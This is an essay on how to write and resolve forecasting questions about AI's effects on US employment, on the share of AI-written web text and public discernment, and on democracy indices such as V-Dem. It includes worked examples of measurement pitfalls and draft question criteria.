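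Forecasters expect much larger changes in individual occupations by 2035: 10% fewer software developers and financial specialists, and 12% more registered nurses. These questions resolve using the Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics, a yearly dataset from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. No other official source covers so many occupations in such detail, but the Bureau advises caution about using it for trends.

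Each year's estimate draws on three years of survey responses, so it can be slow to show a sudden change. If all three years counted equally and an occupation suddenly shrank by 12%, the first estimate afterwards would fall by only about 4%. The Bureau's actual method is more sophisticated, but it can still lag. The survey also leaves out the self-employed, so a designer who loses a job and goes freelance disappears from the count of designers.

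The categories also change. Metaculus resolves every question on the 2025 categories, using a crosswalk (a table that matches new categories to old ones) where necessary. Suppose an occupation has 1,000 workers in 2025 and the Bureau later moves 300 of them into a new category for people who supervise AI agents. The occupation would seem to have lost 30% of its workers, so the judge uses the crosswalk to add the 300 back. This is the right rule, but it is harder to apply when a new category takes people from several old ones, because someone has to estimate how many came from each.

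Forecasters have to wait a long time for questions about jobs to resolve. Metaculus' *How many people will work in these AI-automatable jobs in the US* (2024) covered employment in May 2025 but wasn't due to resolve until May 2026. On the same schedule, a question about occupational employment in 2035 would resolve in 2036.

### Taking AI out of the forecast

None of the main employment questions mentions AI. A war, a recession or a fall in immigration could make them resolve the same way as AI would. Metaculus accepts that the forecast changes "cannot be claimed to be solely driven by AI", but argues that they are mostly due to AI and offers three kinds of evidence.

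The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that employment will grow by about 3% over the decade, even with an ageing population. Metaculus treats this as a forecast for a world with little or no AI, so the gap of just over five percentage points between +3% and the forecasters' −2.24% would be AI's effect. But the gap also includes the effects of their other disagreements with the Bureau, such as how many immigrants will arrive. The Bureau has also built some expected effects of AI into its projections for particular occupations, so its baseline isn't free of AI.

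Metaculus also publishes the reasoning of its five professional forecasters. Several say they based their forecasts on AI, which is useful because they know why they chose them. One nevertheless doubts that AI caused most of the layoffs blamed on it so far, and expects displacement to be slow. This forecaster cites workers who processed photographic film, whose numbers took five years to halve after 2010 even though their technology was close to obsolete.

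The third method is a conditional forecast, which predicts one thing on the assumption that another happens. Metaculus asks how employment will change if scores on AI benchmarks (standard tests of ability) stop improving. The median forecast for 2035 is +0.69%, compared with −2.24% without the condition. Forecasters therefore seem to expect further AI progress to lower the figure by about three percentage points.

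That subtraction slightly understates the effect, because the main forecast already includes some chance of stagnation. If the chance is s,

main forecast = s × (forecast if AI stalls) + (1 − s) × (forecast if AI keeps improving).

With s = 20%, the forecast for continued progress is (−2.24 − 0.2 × 0.69) ÷ 0.8, or about −3.0%. The effect of continued progress is then 3.7 percentage points instead of 2.9. This result is a rough guide, because the formula is exact for averages but only approximate for medians.

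A larger difficulty is that whatever stops AI progress might also affect jobs. If benchmarks stall because a war cuts off the supply of chips, the war will probably reduce employment too. If they stall because investors lose faith, construction workers at data centres will lose their jobs. Forecasters who think of such cases will predict lower employment for the stalled world, which will make AI's effect look smaller than it is. To measure that effect, forecasters would have to imagine a world that differs only in its AI, and the question doesn't ask for that.

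The condition on economic growth instead tests whether forecasters are really predicting a recession. With growth, the median for 2035 is −1.18%, so about half of the expected decline remains. AI may still explain some of the other half. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a finding by Goldman's Joseph Briggs that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns. A forecast that assumes growth may therefore leave out the years in which AI would eliminate the most jobs. Fast growth might also result from powerful AI, in which case the condition selects worlds with more automation.

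Different people answered the three questions, 61 for the main one, 48 for the stagnation question and 41 for the growth question, so some of the gaps may reflect who answered. Metaculus plans to compare answers from the same group, probably its professionals, which would fix this. No plan can fix the scoring, because a conditional question counts only if its condition comes true. If AI keeps improving, nobody will find out how accurate the forecasts for a stalled world were, so those forecasts can show what people believe about AI's effect but can't confirm that they are right.

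### Why the studies disagree

Researchers can better judge whether AI caused job losses by comparing workers whom AI affects more with workers whom it affects less. Metaculus contrasts two early examples. Economists at Stanford found an effect on people starting their careers, while the Budget Lab at Yale saw no strong signal.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), a Stanford paper, used records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. It grouped occupations by exposure, meaning how much of their work AI could do, and followed workers of different ages from late 2022. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations fell by 13% relative to the least exposed. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The paper compared workers within the same firm, so a bad year for one company can't explain the result.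 The decline could still be due to something other than AI that affected young people in particular occupations, such as the end of the hiring boom in software.

The word "relative" matters when turning this finding into a question. If employment in exposed jobs fell by 5% while employment in other jobs grew by 9%, the relative fall would be 1 − 0.95 ÷ 1.09, or about 13%. A question on whether employment in exposed jobs would fall by at least 10% would resolve No, but it would resolve Yes if it were about the relative fall.

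At Yale, Gimbel and colleagues (2025) used the government's monthly household survey and looked at the whole workforce. They measured how far the mix of occupations had changed since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022:

change in mix = ½ × (sum of the absolute changes in each occupation's share of workers).

If 5% of all workers moved from office jobs to care work, the office share would fall by five points and the care share would rise by five, and the measured change in the mix of jobs would be 5%. Thirty-three months after ChatGPT's release, the mix had changed only about one point more than it had over a similar period when the internet was spreading, and part of the change had begun before the release.

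Both findings can be true. If young people in the most exposed jobs make up 2% of the workforce, a 13% fall in their number is about a quarter of one percent of all jobs, which would hardly show up in a measure of the whole workforce. The Yale measure also doesn't distinguish job losses from job growth, since a boom in nursing changes the mix of jobs as much as a collapse in accounting. The Metaculus tournament has a question on this measure, with a median forecast of 12.7% for 2030, down from 14.2% in June.

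Newer evidence mostly points to a real but narrow effect. Faisal reports that an August 2026 study from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab found employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in jobs highly exposed to AI about 19% below its expected level. Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, reports that Goldman in the same month called the effects on hiring "clearly visible" but limited to a few industries and workers. Goldman also found a statistically significant link between AI adoption and higher unemployment across industries, although industries that adopt AI quickly may differ in other ways.

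Other results fit less well. *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that workers aged 35 and older are affected most, with job searches that last about five weeks longer. This contradicts the Stanford result less directly than it seems to, because graduates who are never hired don't count as displaced workers. Young people can therefore suffer most in hiring while older workers suffer most after a layoff. *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026) reports that openings rose in October 2026 in the fields most vulnerable to AI, led by finance and professional services. One month of openings is weak evidence, especially since hiring rates didn't also rise, but it is a reason not to assume a steady decline.

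Question writers could borrow the Stanford design and ask about the employment gap between two groups of occupations. This gap would be a better guide to AI's effect than total employment, because a recession that hit both groups equally would leave it unchanged. Someone would have to choose the occupations in each group before the question opened, and the choice isn't obvious. Published ratings of exposure to AI rate teachers high and warehouse workers low. Yet the Metaculus forecasters expect employment to fall less by 2035 for teachers (3%) than for labourers and movers (6.5%), because parents want human teachers and warehouses will use more robots.

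### A market that halved 62.5 and got 46.9

Most people who ask about AI and jobs want a simpler question. Almost every part of Manifold's seemingly simple *Before what year will AI take 50% of human jobs?* is flawed.

AI appears in the question's title but not in its criteria. The question resolves when U-6, a broad measure of American unemployment, reaches 50%, or when labour force participation falls by half from 62.5%. A commenter noted that bad economic policy could cause this without any further progress in AI. The reply was that unemployment reached only 25% in the Great Depression, so only AI could explain 50%. That defence is fairly good for a 50% threshold. It is much weaker for Manifold's *Before what year will AI take 25% of human jobs?*, which uses the same criteria at half the level, because the COVID-19 pandemic pushed U-6 to about 23% in April 2020.

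The 50% version also contains an arithmetic error. It gives 46.9% as the participation rate after a drop of half from 62.5%, but the correct figure is 31.25%. A rate of 46.9% is a drop of a quarter and is correct in the 25% version, so the author probably copied it from there. With unemployment at 4%, participation of 46.9% would mean that about 45% of adults had jobs, compared with 60% now. The market would have resolved as if AI had taken half of all jobs when it had taken a quarter.

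Another copy of the question has the right figure, 31.3%, but its criteria could still miss large job losses. Suppose participation falls to 45% and a third of the labor force is unemployed. Only 30% of adults then have jobs, half of today's share, yet neither condition is met as long as U-6 stays below 50%. U-6 could also overstate job losses, because it includes part-time workers who want full-time jobs, although the question's fine print says that shorter hours don't matter.

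The question also had no "later" or "never" option. Traders could choose only among years up to 2100, so their probabilities had to add up to 100% on the assumption that the event would happen by then. In the corrected copy, the options up to 2045 added up to 62%, while Manifold's *Will Al take 50% of human jobs before 2045?*, a yes/no question with the same criteria, stood at 15%. Very few people traded on either question, which explains some of the gap, but the missing options surely explain a good deal of it.

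The author eventually cancelled the corrected copy because it was unclear, and posted *In what year will Al take 50% of human jobs?* on Manifold. That question groups the answers by decade, still has no option for "never", and needed a later clarification that only American statistics count.

A better version would separate the loss of jobs from its cause and use several thresholds.

| Part | Draft wording |
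|---|---|
| Questions | Will the employment rate of Americans aged 25 to 54 be lower in 2044 than in 2025 by at least 5%, 10%, 25% or 50% of its 2025 level? Each threshold is a separate yes/no question. |
| Measure | People with a job divided by everyone in the age group, averaged over the 12 months of each year. A fall that has reversed by 2044 doesn't count. |
| Source | The household survey of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, with both years' figures as they stand on 1 March 2045. |
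| What doesn't count | Shorter hours, lower pay or a change of occupation. |
| AI's part | Each threshold has a second question: "If AI had stayed at its 2025 level, would the fall have been smaller than this?" Nine named labour economists vote in December 2045, and the majority decides. |
| If the threshold isn't reached | The first question resolves No, and the question about AI is annulled. |
| Fallback | If the survey has ended, the judge uses the official survey that replaced it. If there is none, all the questions are annulled. |

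The two kinds of question could resolve differently if the recession of 2007–09 were repeated. The employment rate for this age group fell from about 80% in 2007 to 75% in 2010, a relative fall of 6%. Under the draft, the same fall by 2044 would resolve the 5% question Yes, but the economists would answer No to the second question if AI had nothing to do with it. Cases with both causes are harder. If a recession lowered the rate by 4% and AI lowered it by another 3%, the economists should answer Yes, because the fall would have stayed under 5% without AI. They should also answer Yes if asked the same question about the recession.

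## Settling questions about damage to public knowledge

Statistical offices count jobs every month, but none publishes a measure of how accurate people's beliefs are, so questions about AI's effect on public knowledge have to use proxies. These questions often conflate three things: how much AI-generated content exists, how much of it people consume, and whether people's beliefs become less accurate.

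In music, the first two can be far apart. The streaming service Deezer runs a detector on the tracks it receives. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports that nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks arrived each day as of October 2026, making up more than half of all uploads on peak days. Those tracks attract only 1–3% of streams, and Deezer found that up to 85% of their streams in 2025 were fraudulent. If that proportion still holds, real listeners' plays of AI-generated tracks make up as little as 0.15–0.45% of all streams on the service.

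A question about uploads would need to name the period, since the AI share can exceed half on peak days but stay below half for the month. The problem with a question about listening is that Deezer partly controls the answer. Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) attributes the low share of streams to the company's policy of keeping AI tracks out of recommendations, and users will soon be able to hide them from searches too. If Deezer dropped the policy, AI's share of streams could jump without any change in listeners' tastes or in the music AI produces.

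Deezer has no figure for the third thing, accuracy, because songs aren't true or false. For text, accuracy matters most of the three. A web full of accurate AI-written pages might leave people better informed, even if AI's share of culture is worrying as a sign of disempowerment. A few false stories that everybody reads could do much more damage to public knowledge.

### Correcting a detector's mistakes

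Most estimates of AI text classify one item at a time. A detector gives each text a score, and researchers count the texts above a cut-off. Some of those flags are wrong. A detector's sensitivity is the share of AI texts that it flags, and its specificity is the share of human texts that it correctly leaves alone. The measured share therefore mixes real finds with false alarms:

measured share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

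Solving for the true share gives

true share = (measured share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose a detector with 90% sensitivity and 96% specificity flags 10% of pages as AI-generated. The true share is 0.06 ÷ 0.86, or about 7%. In a sample of 1,000 pages, the detector would correctly flag 63 of the 70 AI pages and wrongly flag 37 of the 930 human ones. If the specificity were 90%, the true share would be zero, because the detector would flag 10% of the pages in a collection that contained no AI text.

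Measuring the two error rates is the hard part. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) used 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They treated every flag on a page archived before 2022 as a false alarm, because hardly anyone was publishing AI text then. They had set their main detector, Open Pangram, to flag 1% of human-written test texts, but it flagged 4.5% of the pre-2022 pages in English only and 28.5% of those that combined English with another language. Someone relying on the 1% figure would have wrongly concluded that AI wrote more than a quarter of those bilingual pages.

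Researchers have to measure a detector's sensitivity on texts they know AI wrote. Open Pangram detected 72% of AI texts in a large English benchmark and 36% in other languages. It scored almost perfectly on another collection, but its makers had trained it on related texts. Including that collection would have raised the average sensitivity from about 73% to 90% and lowered the estimated share of AI-written text on the web by roughly 20%. For non-English pages, the denominator of the correction formula is about 0.37, so an error of one percentage point in the measured share becomes an error of 2.7 points in the corrected share.

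A question also has to define AI text, including whether editing counts. Open Pangram flagged 94% of a set of essays and scientific texts that people had co-written with AI models, while another detector, Binoculars, flagged 34%. Comparisons between countries need extra care because detectors tend to be biased against people who aren't native writers of English, as *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) notes.

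### Measuring a whole body of text at once

The alternative is to estimate the AI share of a collection without judging any single document. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) describes one version, which treats the words in a collection as a mixture:

all text = (1 − α) × human text + α × AI text

Researchers measure how often words appear in known human and AI samples, then find the share of AI text, α, that best fits the collection. The AI sample is the weak point, because different models and prompts produce different words. Two studies that used this approach on the same computer-science abstracts estimated α at 35% and 18%.

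*Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) estimates AI use without needing a sample of AI text. It examines 1.19 million open-access biomedical papers and 379 words that became unusually common after ChatGPT's release. One of those words, "these", appeared in 50% of abstracts in December 2025, whereas the trend from 2018 to 2022 predicted 33%. AI editing can add the word only to the 67% of abstracts that would otherwise lack it. So even if AI put "these" into every abstract it edited, it must have edited at least 0.17 ÷ 0.67, or about 25%, of all abstracts.

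Tracking a single word that AI tends to use gives only a minimum for the share of papers edited with AI, because AI doesn't always use that word. Holzwarth and colleagues therefore combined words until nearly every AI-edited paper would contain at least one. For full papers, they estimated that 89% were AI-edited in December 2025.

That number covers papers in which AI wrote or edited any part, so one polished paragraph is enough for a paper to count. The estimate for random 255-word passages from Methods sections was 32%. Simpler counts are much lower. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) puts the surplus of papers with telltale words at about 12% of world output in 2024, while Holzwarth and colleagues estimate 52% of biomedical papers for the same year. The two collections of papers differ, but most of the gap probably comes from the method, because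 counting particular words misses AI-edited papers that don't use them.

### Is a tenth of the web AI-written, or a third?

Three other large studies used detectors from the same company as Open Pangram. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) sampled English pages for the Pew Research Center. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) looked only at newly published sites. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) covered articles from newspapers' websites.

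| Study | Sample | Method | Estimated AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | 5.1 million web pages, 2019–2026 | Two detectors, corrected for errors | 24% of all pages and 32.8% of English-only pages in August 2026 |
| Bestvater and colleagues | 490,000 English web pages, 2021–2026 | One detector, uncorrected | 10% of pages in July 2026, and 35% of those dated after ChatGPT's release |
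| Dolezal and colleagues | English sites first archived from August 2022 to May 2025 | One detector, uncorrected | About 35% of new sites by mid-2025 |
| *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* | 186,000 articles from 1,500 newspapers, summer 2025 | One detector | About 9% of articles |
| Holzwarth and colleagues | 1.19 million biomedical papers, 2017–2025 | Word frequencies | 89% of papers in December 2025 |

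AI text makes up a larger share of new pages than of the whole web, which still holds decades of older writing, so question writers have to specify which of the two they mean. The figure for new pages is also less certain. According to the methodology for Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, and those pages aren't a random subset.

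The gap between 10% and 32.8% is harder to explain, because both figures describe English pages in the same archive, a month apart, and both studies used Open Pangram. Correcting Pew's 10% for detector errors closes little of the gap. The detector flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, which implies about 99% specificity. With 72% sensitivity, the true share would be (0.10 − 0.01) ÷ (0.72 − 0.01), or 12.7%. The true share would be 32.8% only if the detector caught 28% of AI pages.

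Visokay and colleagues also left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text and pages they couldn't read, together 42% of the archive. Even if none of those pages contained AI text, the share would fall only to about 19%. Much of the remaining difference probably comes from the cut-off and from how each team extracted text from a page. Pew chose a cut-off that matched the results of Pangram's commercial model, and its false-alarm rate on old pages was less than a quarter of the other team's. A stricter cut-off also misses more AI text, so 72% is probably too high for Pew.

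Forecasters should therefore be wary of the narrow range that Visokay and colleagues give for English pages, 32.2% to 33.4%, because it reflects uncertainty within their model. A different reasonable set-up could give an estimate far outside it. A question on whether AI had written a quarter of English web pages by the summer of 2026 would resolve Yes using one source and No using the other. Its criteria would have to name the detector, the cut-off, the minimum length and the correction.

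Web readers probably see less AI text than a count of pages suggests, a gap similar to the one between uploads and streams. Visokay and colleagues ranked sites by how many links they receive from other well-linked sites. AI text appeared on 27.5% of pages in the least connected group, which includes a Louisville dog-walking service and a Swedish rabbit breeder, compared with 11.6% in the most connected group. Links are only a rough guide to what people visit, however.

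### When the writing changes and the detector doesn't

AI writing can become harder to detect while a multi-year question is open. Suppose AI writes 30% of pages in both 2027 and 2031. The detector's specificity stays at 98%, but its sensitivity falls from 90% to 60% because newer models write more like people. The measured share drops from 28.4% to 19.4%. Correcting the 2031 figure with the old sensitivity gives 19.8%, so a question on whether the AI share would fall below 20% resolves Yes even though the true share is still 30%.

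Visokay and colleagues acknowledge this problem. After 2021, they can separate a change in sensitivity from a change in the amount of AI text only by assuming that sensitivity shifted once and then stayed constant. Much of their test material also came from 2023 models.

Updating the detector causes the opposite error. Pangram's newer commercial model catches 71% of AI texts in languages other than English, about twice as many as the open model. A judge who switched to it halfway through would record a surge in AI text that came from better detection.

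Human writing changes too. Holzwarth and colleagues point out that people may pick up AI's vocabulary, or avoid words such as "delves" because they now look suspicious. Nobody knows which effect is stronger, but either way, a trend based on data from 2018 to 2022 becomes a worse guide to human writing each year.

The best remedy is for the judge to save the web pages from both years, rather than the detector, and run one detector on all of them at the end. The detector's error rates still have to be measured separately for each year, so someone must save output from the popular models of both 2027 and 2031. Texts known to be written by humans are harder to get, since nobody can now assume that a new web page is free of AI writing. A sponsor could pay people to write under supervision.

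### What trust surveys measure

Surveys of trust seem to measure the harm more directly, and they are cheap and regular. The best-known international one is the Reuters Institute's Digital News Report, an online survey of almost 100,000 people. The University of Oxford's *Trust in news is at a ten-year low* reports that 37% of respondents in the 2026 survey trust the news, and that trust fell in 29 of 48 markets.

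In the United States, Gallup's *Trust in Media at New Low of 28% in U.S* reports that trust was 28% in September 2025, down from 31% a year earlier. Mediaite's *Trust in Media Sinks to All-Time Low* reports a margin of error of ±4 points. If both polls had that margin, the difference between them has a margin of about ±5.7 points, so the three-point fall could easily be noise. A yearly question on whether trust will reach a new low would often be decided by chance.

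Most of the long decline in Americans' trust in the media came before modern AI. The share who trusted it fell from between 68% and 72% in the 1970s to 53% in 1997 and 40% in 2020. About 30 of the 42 points lost since the 1970s were gone by 2020, two years before ChatGPT appeared. A question about AI's effect would need to resolve on whether trust falls faster than the old trend, and even a faster fall could have another cause.

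The wording of a survey question also affects what it measures. Gallup asks about trust in "newspapers, TV and radio" to report the news fully, accurately and fairly, so people who get all their news from a chatbot are asked about sources they no longer use. Edelman asks more broadly in its yearly Trust Barometer whether people trust the media to do what is right, which invites them to judge motives as much as accuracy. Pew Research Center asked Americans in August 2025 how easily they could tell what was true in the news, and 51% said they found it difficult. These answers measure confidence, and the people most thoroughly fooled by false stories may find it easy.

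Trust can also change with the party in power. AP-NORC (2026), a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, asked about information from federal agencies before the 2024 election and again in 2026, after the presidency had passed from a Democrat to a Republican. The share with at least moderate trust rose from 26% to 49% among Republicans and fell from 72% to 41% among Democrats. A change in the quality of the information alone is not a plausible explanation for such large shifts in opposite directions.

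The deeper objection is that less trust may be justified. If half the stories in someone's feed used to be reliable and now a third are, believing fewer of them is good judgement. *'Unsettled Time'* (2026), from the international network of investigative journalists GIJN, predicts that trust will fall further as people move to less trustworthy platforms such as social media and AI chatbots. But distrust can go too far. People who assume that everything might be fake will also dismiss genuine evidence, which helps anyone it incriminates. A trust survey can't distinguish this excessive distrust from good judgement.

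### Testing what people believe

A better measure is discernment. Researchers show people some true statements and some false ones and ask which they believe, then subtract the share of false statements believed from the share of true statements believed. The audit of hospital oversight uses the same subtraction.

| | Both readers before | Reader A after | Reader B after |
|---|---|---|---|
| True statements believed | 80% | 60% | 60% |
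| False statements believed | 50% | 20% | 50% |
| All statements believed | 65% | 40% | 55% |
| **Discernment** | 30 points | 40 points | 10 points |

Reader A lost more trust than Reader B but became better at telling true from false, while Reader B became much worse at it. Resolving a question on trust alone would therefore wrongly rank Reader A as more harmed.

The most regular current measure of belief covers only half of this. The *Reality Gap Index*, from NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, uses a YouGov survey to find the share of Americans who believe at least one of the top three false claims in circulation. Because it counts only belief in false claims, a person who believed nothing at all would get a perfect result. At its launch, the index stood at 49% for June 2025. It could reach that level even if only a fifth of people believed each claim. If those beliefs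 were independent, 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, would believe at least one.

The index also varies with the claims included in each survey. It reached 64% in the summer of 2025, when two especially viral stories were about martial law in Washington and an alligator-filled moat around a Florida detention centre, and it averaged 46% over seven months of that year. beSpacific's *Nearly Half of Americans in 2025 Believed False Claims* reproduces NewsGuard's caution that such swings may reflect the appeal of a particular claim more than people's gullibility. NewsGuard has since moved from monthly to quarterly surveys, so any question that named a month would have no monthly figure to resolve it.

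Knowledge tests with fixed questions, such as what the unemployment rate is or whether a vaccine is approved, avoid this problem for a while. But facts go out of date, and people learn the answers to questions that appear every year. The questions also have to test the right skill. Wendel reports that in a survey Deezer commissioned in 2025, 97% of people failed to tell two AI songs from one human song. If passing meant labelling all three correctly, random guessing would have succeeded 12.5% of the time, so listeners did worse than chance. But the survey tested whether people could recognise AI, and a reader can fail to recognise an AI-written article and still know whether it's true.

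More AI text doesn't necessarily mean more falsehood. Dolezal and colleagues found no significant link between the AI share of new sites in a month and the rate of false statements on them, although most of the American adults they surveyed believed there was one. With only 33 months to compare, they could have missed a modest effect. In the newspaper study, articles that the detector flagged were 8.2 times more likely to contain invented claims than human-written ones. Both results can be true, since newspapers are a small part of the web and their human-written articles are a high standard for comparison. The supply of AI text therefore can't be used to measure what people believe.

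### A question that pairs supply with belief

A writer could ask about the two together, with one measure for each.

| Part | Draft wording |
|---|---|
| Question | Between October 2027 and October 2030, will the AI share of English web pages rise by at least 25 percentage points, and will Americans' discernment fall by at least 5 points? Forecasters give a probability to each of the four combinations of answers. |
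| AI share | 20,000 English-only pages, drawn at random from the first Common Crawl archive that starts after 1 October in each year. Pages need at least 500 characters of main text. AI-edited pages count. |
| Detector | A named university team chooses one detector in January 2031, runs it on both samples and corrects each result with the formula above. |
| Error rates | In each year the team saves 2,000 texts from the five most-used AI models and 2,000 that people wrote under supervision. |
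| Discernment | In each October, 4,000 randomly chosen adults each judge 10 true and 10 false statements in supervised interviews, so that nobody can have an AI answer for them. |
| Statements | 200 true and 200 false statements a year, drawn at random from those that two named fact-checking organisations rated in the previous six months. |
| Deadline | 30 June 2031. The team's first published report counts. |
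| Fallback | If the team can't complete both measures for both years, the platform annuls the question. |

The AI share of English-only pages has risen by 10.8 percentage points a year since January 2025, according to Visokay and colleagues. Three more years at that rate would add about 32 points, so a threshold of 25 points could still be reached if growth slowed somewhat.

The number of statements matters because some falsehoods are much more believable than others. If the share of people who believe a statement typically varies by 15 points from one statement to the next, then with 40 true and 40 false statements a year, the random selection of statements alone would typically move the difference between the two surveys by 4.7 points. Discernment would appear to fall by at least 5 points about 15% of the time when nothing had changed. With 200 of each, that chance drops to about 1%. Interviewing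 more people wouldn't reduce this error, because they would all be judging the same unusually easy or hard statements.

Asking for all four combinations also shows what forecasters think about the connection. Suppose one gives these probabilities.

| | Discernment falls by 5 points or more | It doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| AI share rises by 25 points or more | 27% | 43% |
| It doesn't | 3% | 27% |

This forecaster gives a 30% chance that discernment will fall. But the chance is 27 ÷ 70, or 39%, if AI text spreads quickly, and 3 ÷ 30, or 10%, if it doesn't. Asking two separate questions would not have revealed that difference. The forecaster may believe that AI text misleads people, or may expect something else, such as a bitter election campaign full of cheap propaganda, to change both measures. If both changes occur, that won't show which explanation is right. It would help to recruit some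 of the respondents in 2027, record which pages they open, and check whether discernment falls most among those who read the most AI text.

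## Settling questions about concentrated power

A survey of people's beliefs can't show who has power over them. Metaculus' *Five Years After AGI* (2024), a series of 33 forecasting questions, covers how power will be distributed once AGI exists and whether AI companies might hold all of it. Answering these questions takes separate measures of political and economic power, because either can become concentrated without the other. A democracy could buy all its AI from one company, for example. Political scientists score how accountable governments are to voters, courts and legislatures, while economists measure how much of a market a few firms hold.

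### Three scores for one country

The best-known democracy scores all depend on judgement. Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) rates countries out of 100, with up to 40 points for political rights and 60 for civil liberties. The Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU) scores 167 countries out of 10 in each of five categories, including civil liberties and the functioning of government, and averages the results. Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project based at the University of Gothenburg, draws on more than 4,200 experts. Its Liberal Democracy Index runs from 0 to 1.

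All three scores for the United States fell in 2025, according to Pew Research Center's *Multiple indicators show a decline in the health of America's democracy*.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Fall as a share of the scale | Category in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-Dem | 0.75 | 0.57 | 18% | Electoral democracy, down from liberal democracy |
| Freedom House | 84 | 81 | 3% | Free, as before |
| EIU | 7.85 | 7.65 | 2% | Flawed democracy, as before |

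A question on whether the American score would fall by at least 5% of the scale would have resolved Yes on V-Dem's index and No on the other two. Averaging explains part of the difference. In EIU's *Democracy Index 2025* (2026), the American score for the functioning of government fell from 6.43 to 5.71, but this lowered the total score by only 0.14 because the total is an average of five categories.

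V-Dem combines an electoral score, E, with a liberal score, L, which covers civil liberties, the rule of law and checks on the executive:

index = 0.25 × E^1.585 + 0.25 × L + 0.5 × E^1.585 × L

Because of the last term, a low score on one part reduces how much the other adds to the total. With the American scores for 2025, E = 0.74 and L = 0.75, the formula gives about 0.57. In 2024 E was 0.84, which implies L was about 0.89. A plain average of E and L would have fallen by 0.12 from 2024 to 2025, while the formula's result fell by 0.18.

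These scores also lag behind events. In July 2026, Bright Line Watch surveyed 568 political scientists, who saw a partial rebound in American democracy. The scores for 2025 had come out earlier in 2026 and couldn't reflect it.

### How V-Dem turns opinions into a number

V-Dem's experts answer questions such as how often a country's government obeys its highest court, usually by choosing a grade from 0 to 4. Some experts are stricter than others, and some are less consistent. V-Dem therefore uses a statistical model in which each expert has personal cut-offs between grades and a personal level of reliability:

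chance of grade k or lower = Φ(expert's cut-off for k − expert's reliability × true level)

Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given value. Nobody observes the true level, so the model estimates it together with the cut-offs and reliabilities. Suppose one expert gives a court system a 2 and another gives it a 3. If the first expert has usually been a grade lower when both rated the same cases, the model treats the two ratings as close to agreement. Experts have cases in common partly because some rate several countries and partly because many grade the same invented cases.

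The result is a range of plausible values. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) gives the American score of 0.57 a standard deviation of 0.054. A question asking whether the score would be below 0.60 would resolve Yes, but there would still be a 29% chance that the true level was above 0.60 (assuming a bell curve). Rankings are even less reliable. Slovakia, the United States and Greece all score 0.57 and rank 50th, 51st and 52nd. An American score 0.02 higher would match Croatia's in 46th place, and one 0.02 lower would match Timor-Leste's in 54th.

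The fall of 0.18 is too large to dismiss as noise, because it would be more than twice the typical error in the difference even if the errors for the two years were independent. But four of V-Dem's five principal investigators write, in a commentary printed with the report, that scores for 175 of 179 countries didn't change significantly in 2025. For those countries, a question on whether the score would fall would have been close to a coin toss.

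The commentary also calls the cut-offs between V-Dem's categories arbitrary. The same problem affects EIU, whose line for a "full democracy" is close to France's usual score. In 2025 France rose back above that line, so a question about its category would have resolved as a change even though it stayed 26th in the world.

Each year V-Dem also recruits more experts and recalculates its scores for every past year. Suppose a question asks whether the American score for 2030 will be below 0.57, the published score for 2025. If the 2031 edition raises the 2025 score to 0.61 and puts 2030 at 0.59, the question resolves No, even though that edition shows a decline. As with the welfare agency's figures, the judge should take both years' scores from the same edition.

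V-Dem reassesses its election indicators only in years when a country holds an election, so the American score for 2025 still includes the free and fair election of 2024. If a question compares 2025 with 2026, the scores could therefore show a sudden change that had built up over both years. It is safer to compare two years with the same kind of election.

Questions about democracy worldwide also need to specify how countries are weighted. Nord and colleagues estimate that democracy is back to its 1995 level if every country counts equally, its 1989 level if countries are weighted by territory, and its 1978 level if they are weighted by population. Weighted by GDP, it is at its lowest in over 50 years. The GDP measure is probably the most relevant to fears about AI, since rich countries are likely to control most of the technology, but it can also fall just because an autocracy's economy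 grows.

### Are the experts too gloomy?

Little and Meng (2023), in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, argued that changes in how experts score countries might account for much of the reported global decline in democracy. They looked at indicators that need less judgement, such as how well incumbents do in elections, and found little evidence of a worldwide decline over the previous decade. One explanation for the difference is that experts who keep reading about democratic decline become more pessimistic about the countries they rate. Another, which Little and Meng couldn't rule out, is that leaders now undermine democracy in subtler ways that don't show up in election results.

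*Resilience of Democracy's Third Wave* supports their suspicion with the case of Ukraine. V-Dem lowered the country's score even though it had fairly free elections, varied media and no arrests of opposition leaders under its new government. Freedom House's reply, *Difficult to Count, Important to Measure*, attributes the disagreement to Little and Meng's narrower range of indicators. Bergeron-Boutin, Carey and colleagues, in *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion*, searched 19 waves of Bright Line Watch surveys for signs of the bias and found none, though they had no direct test of it.

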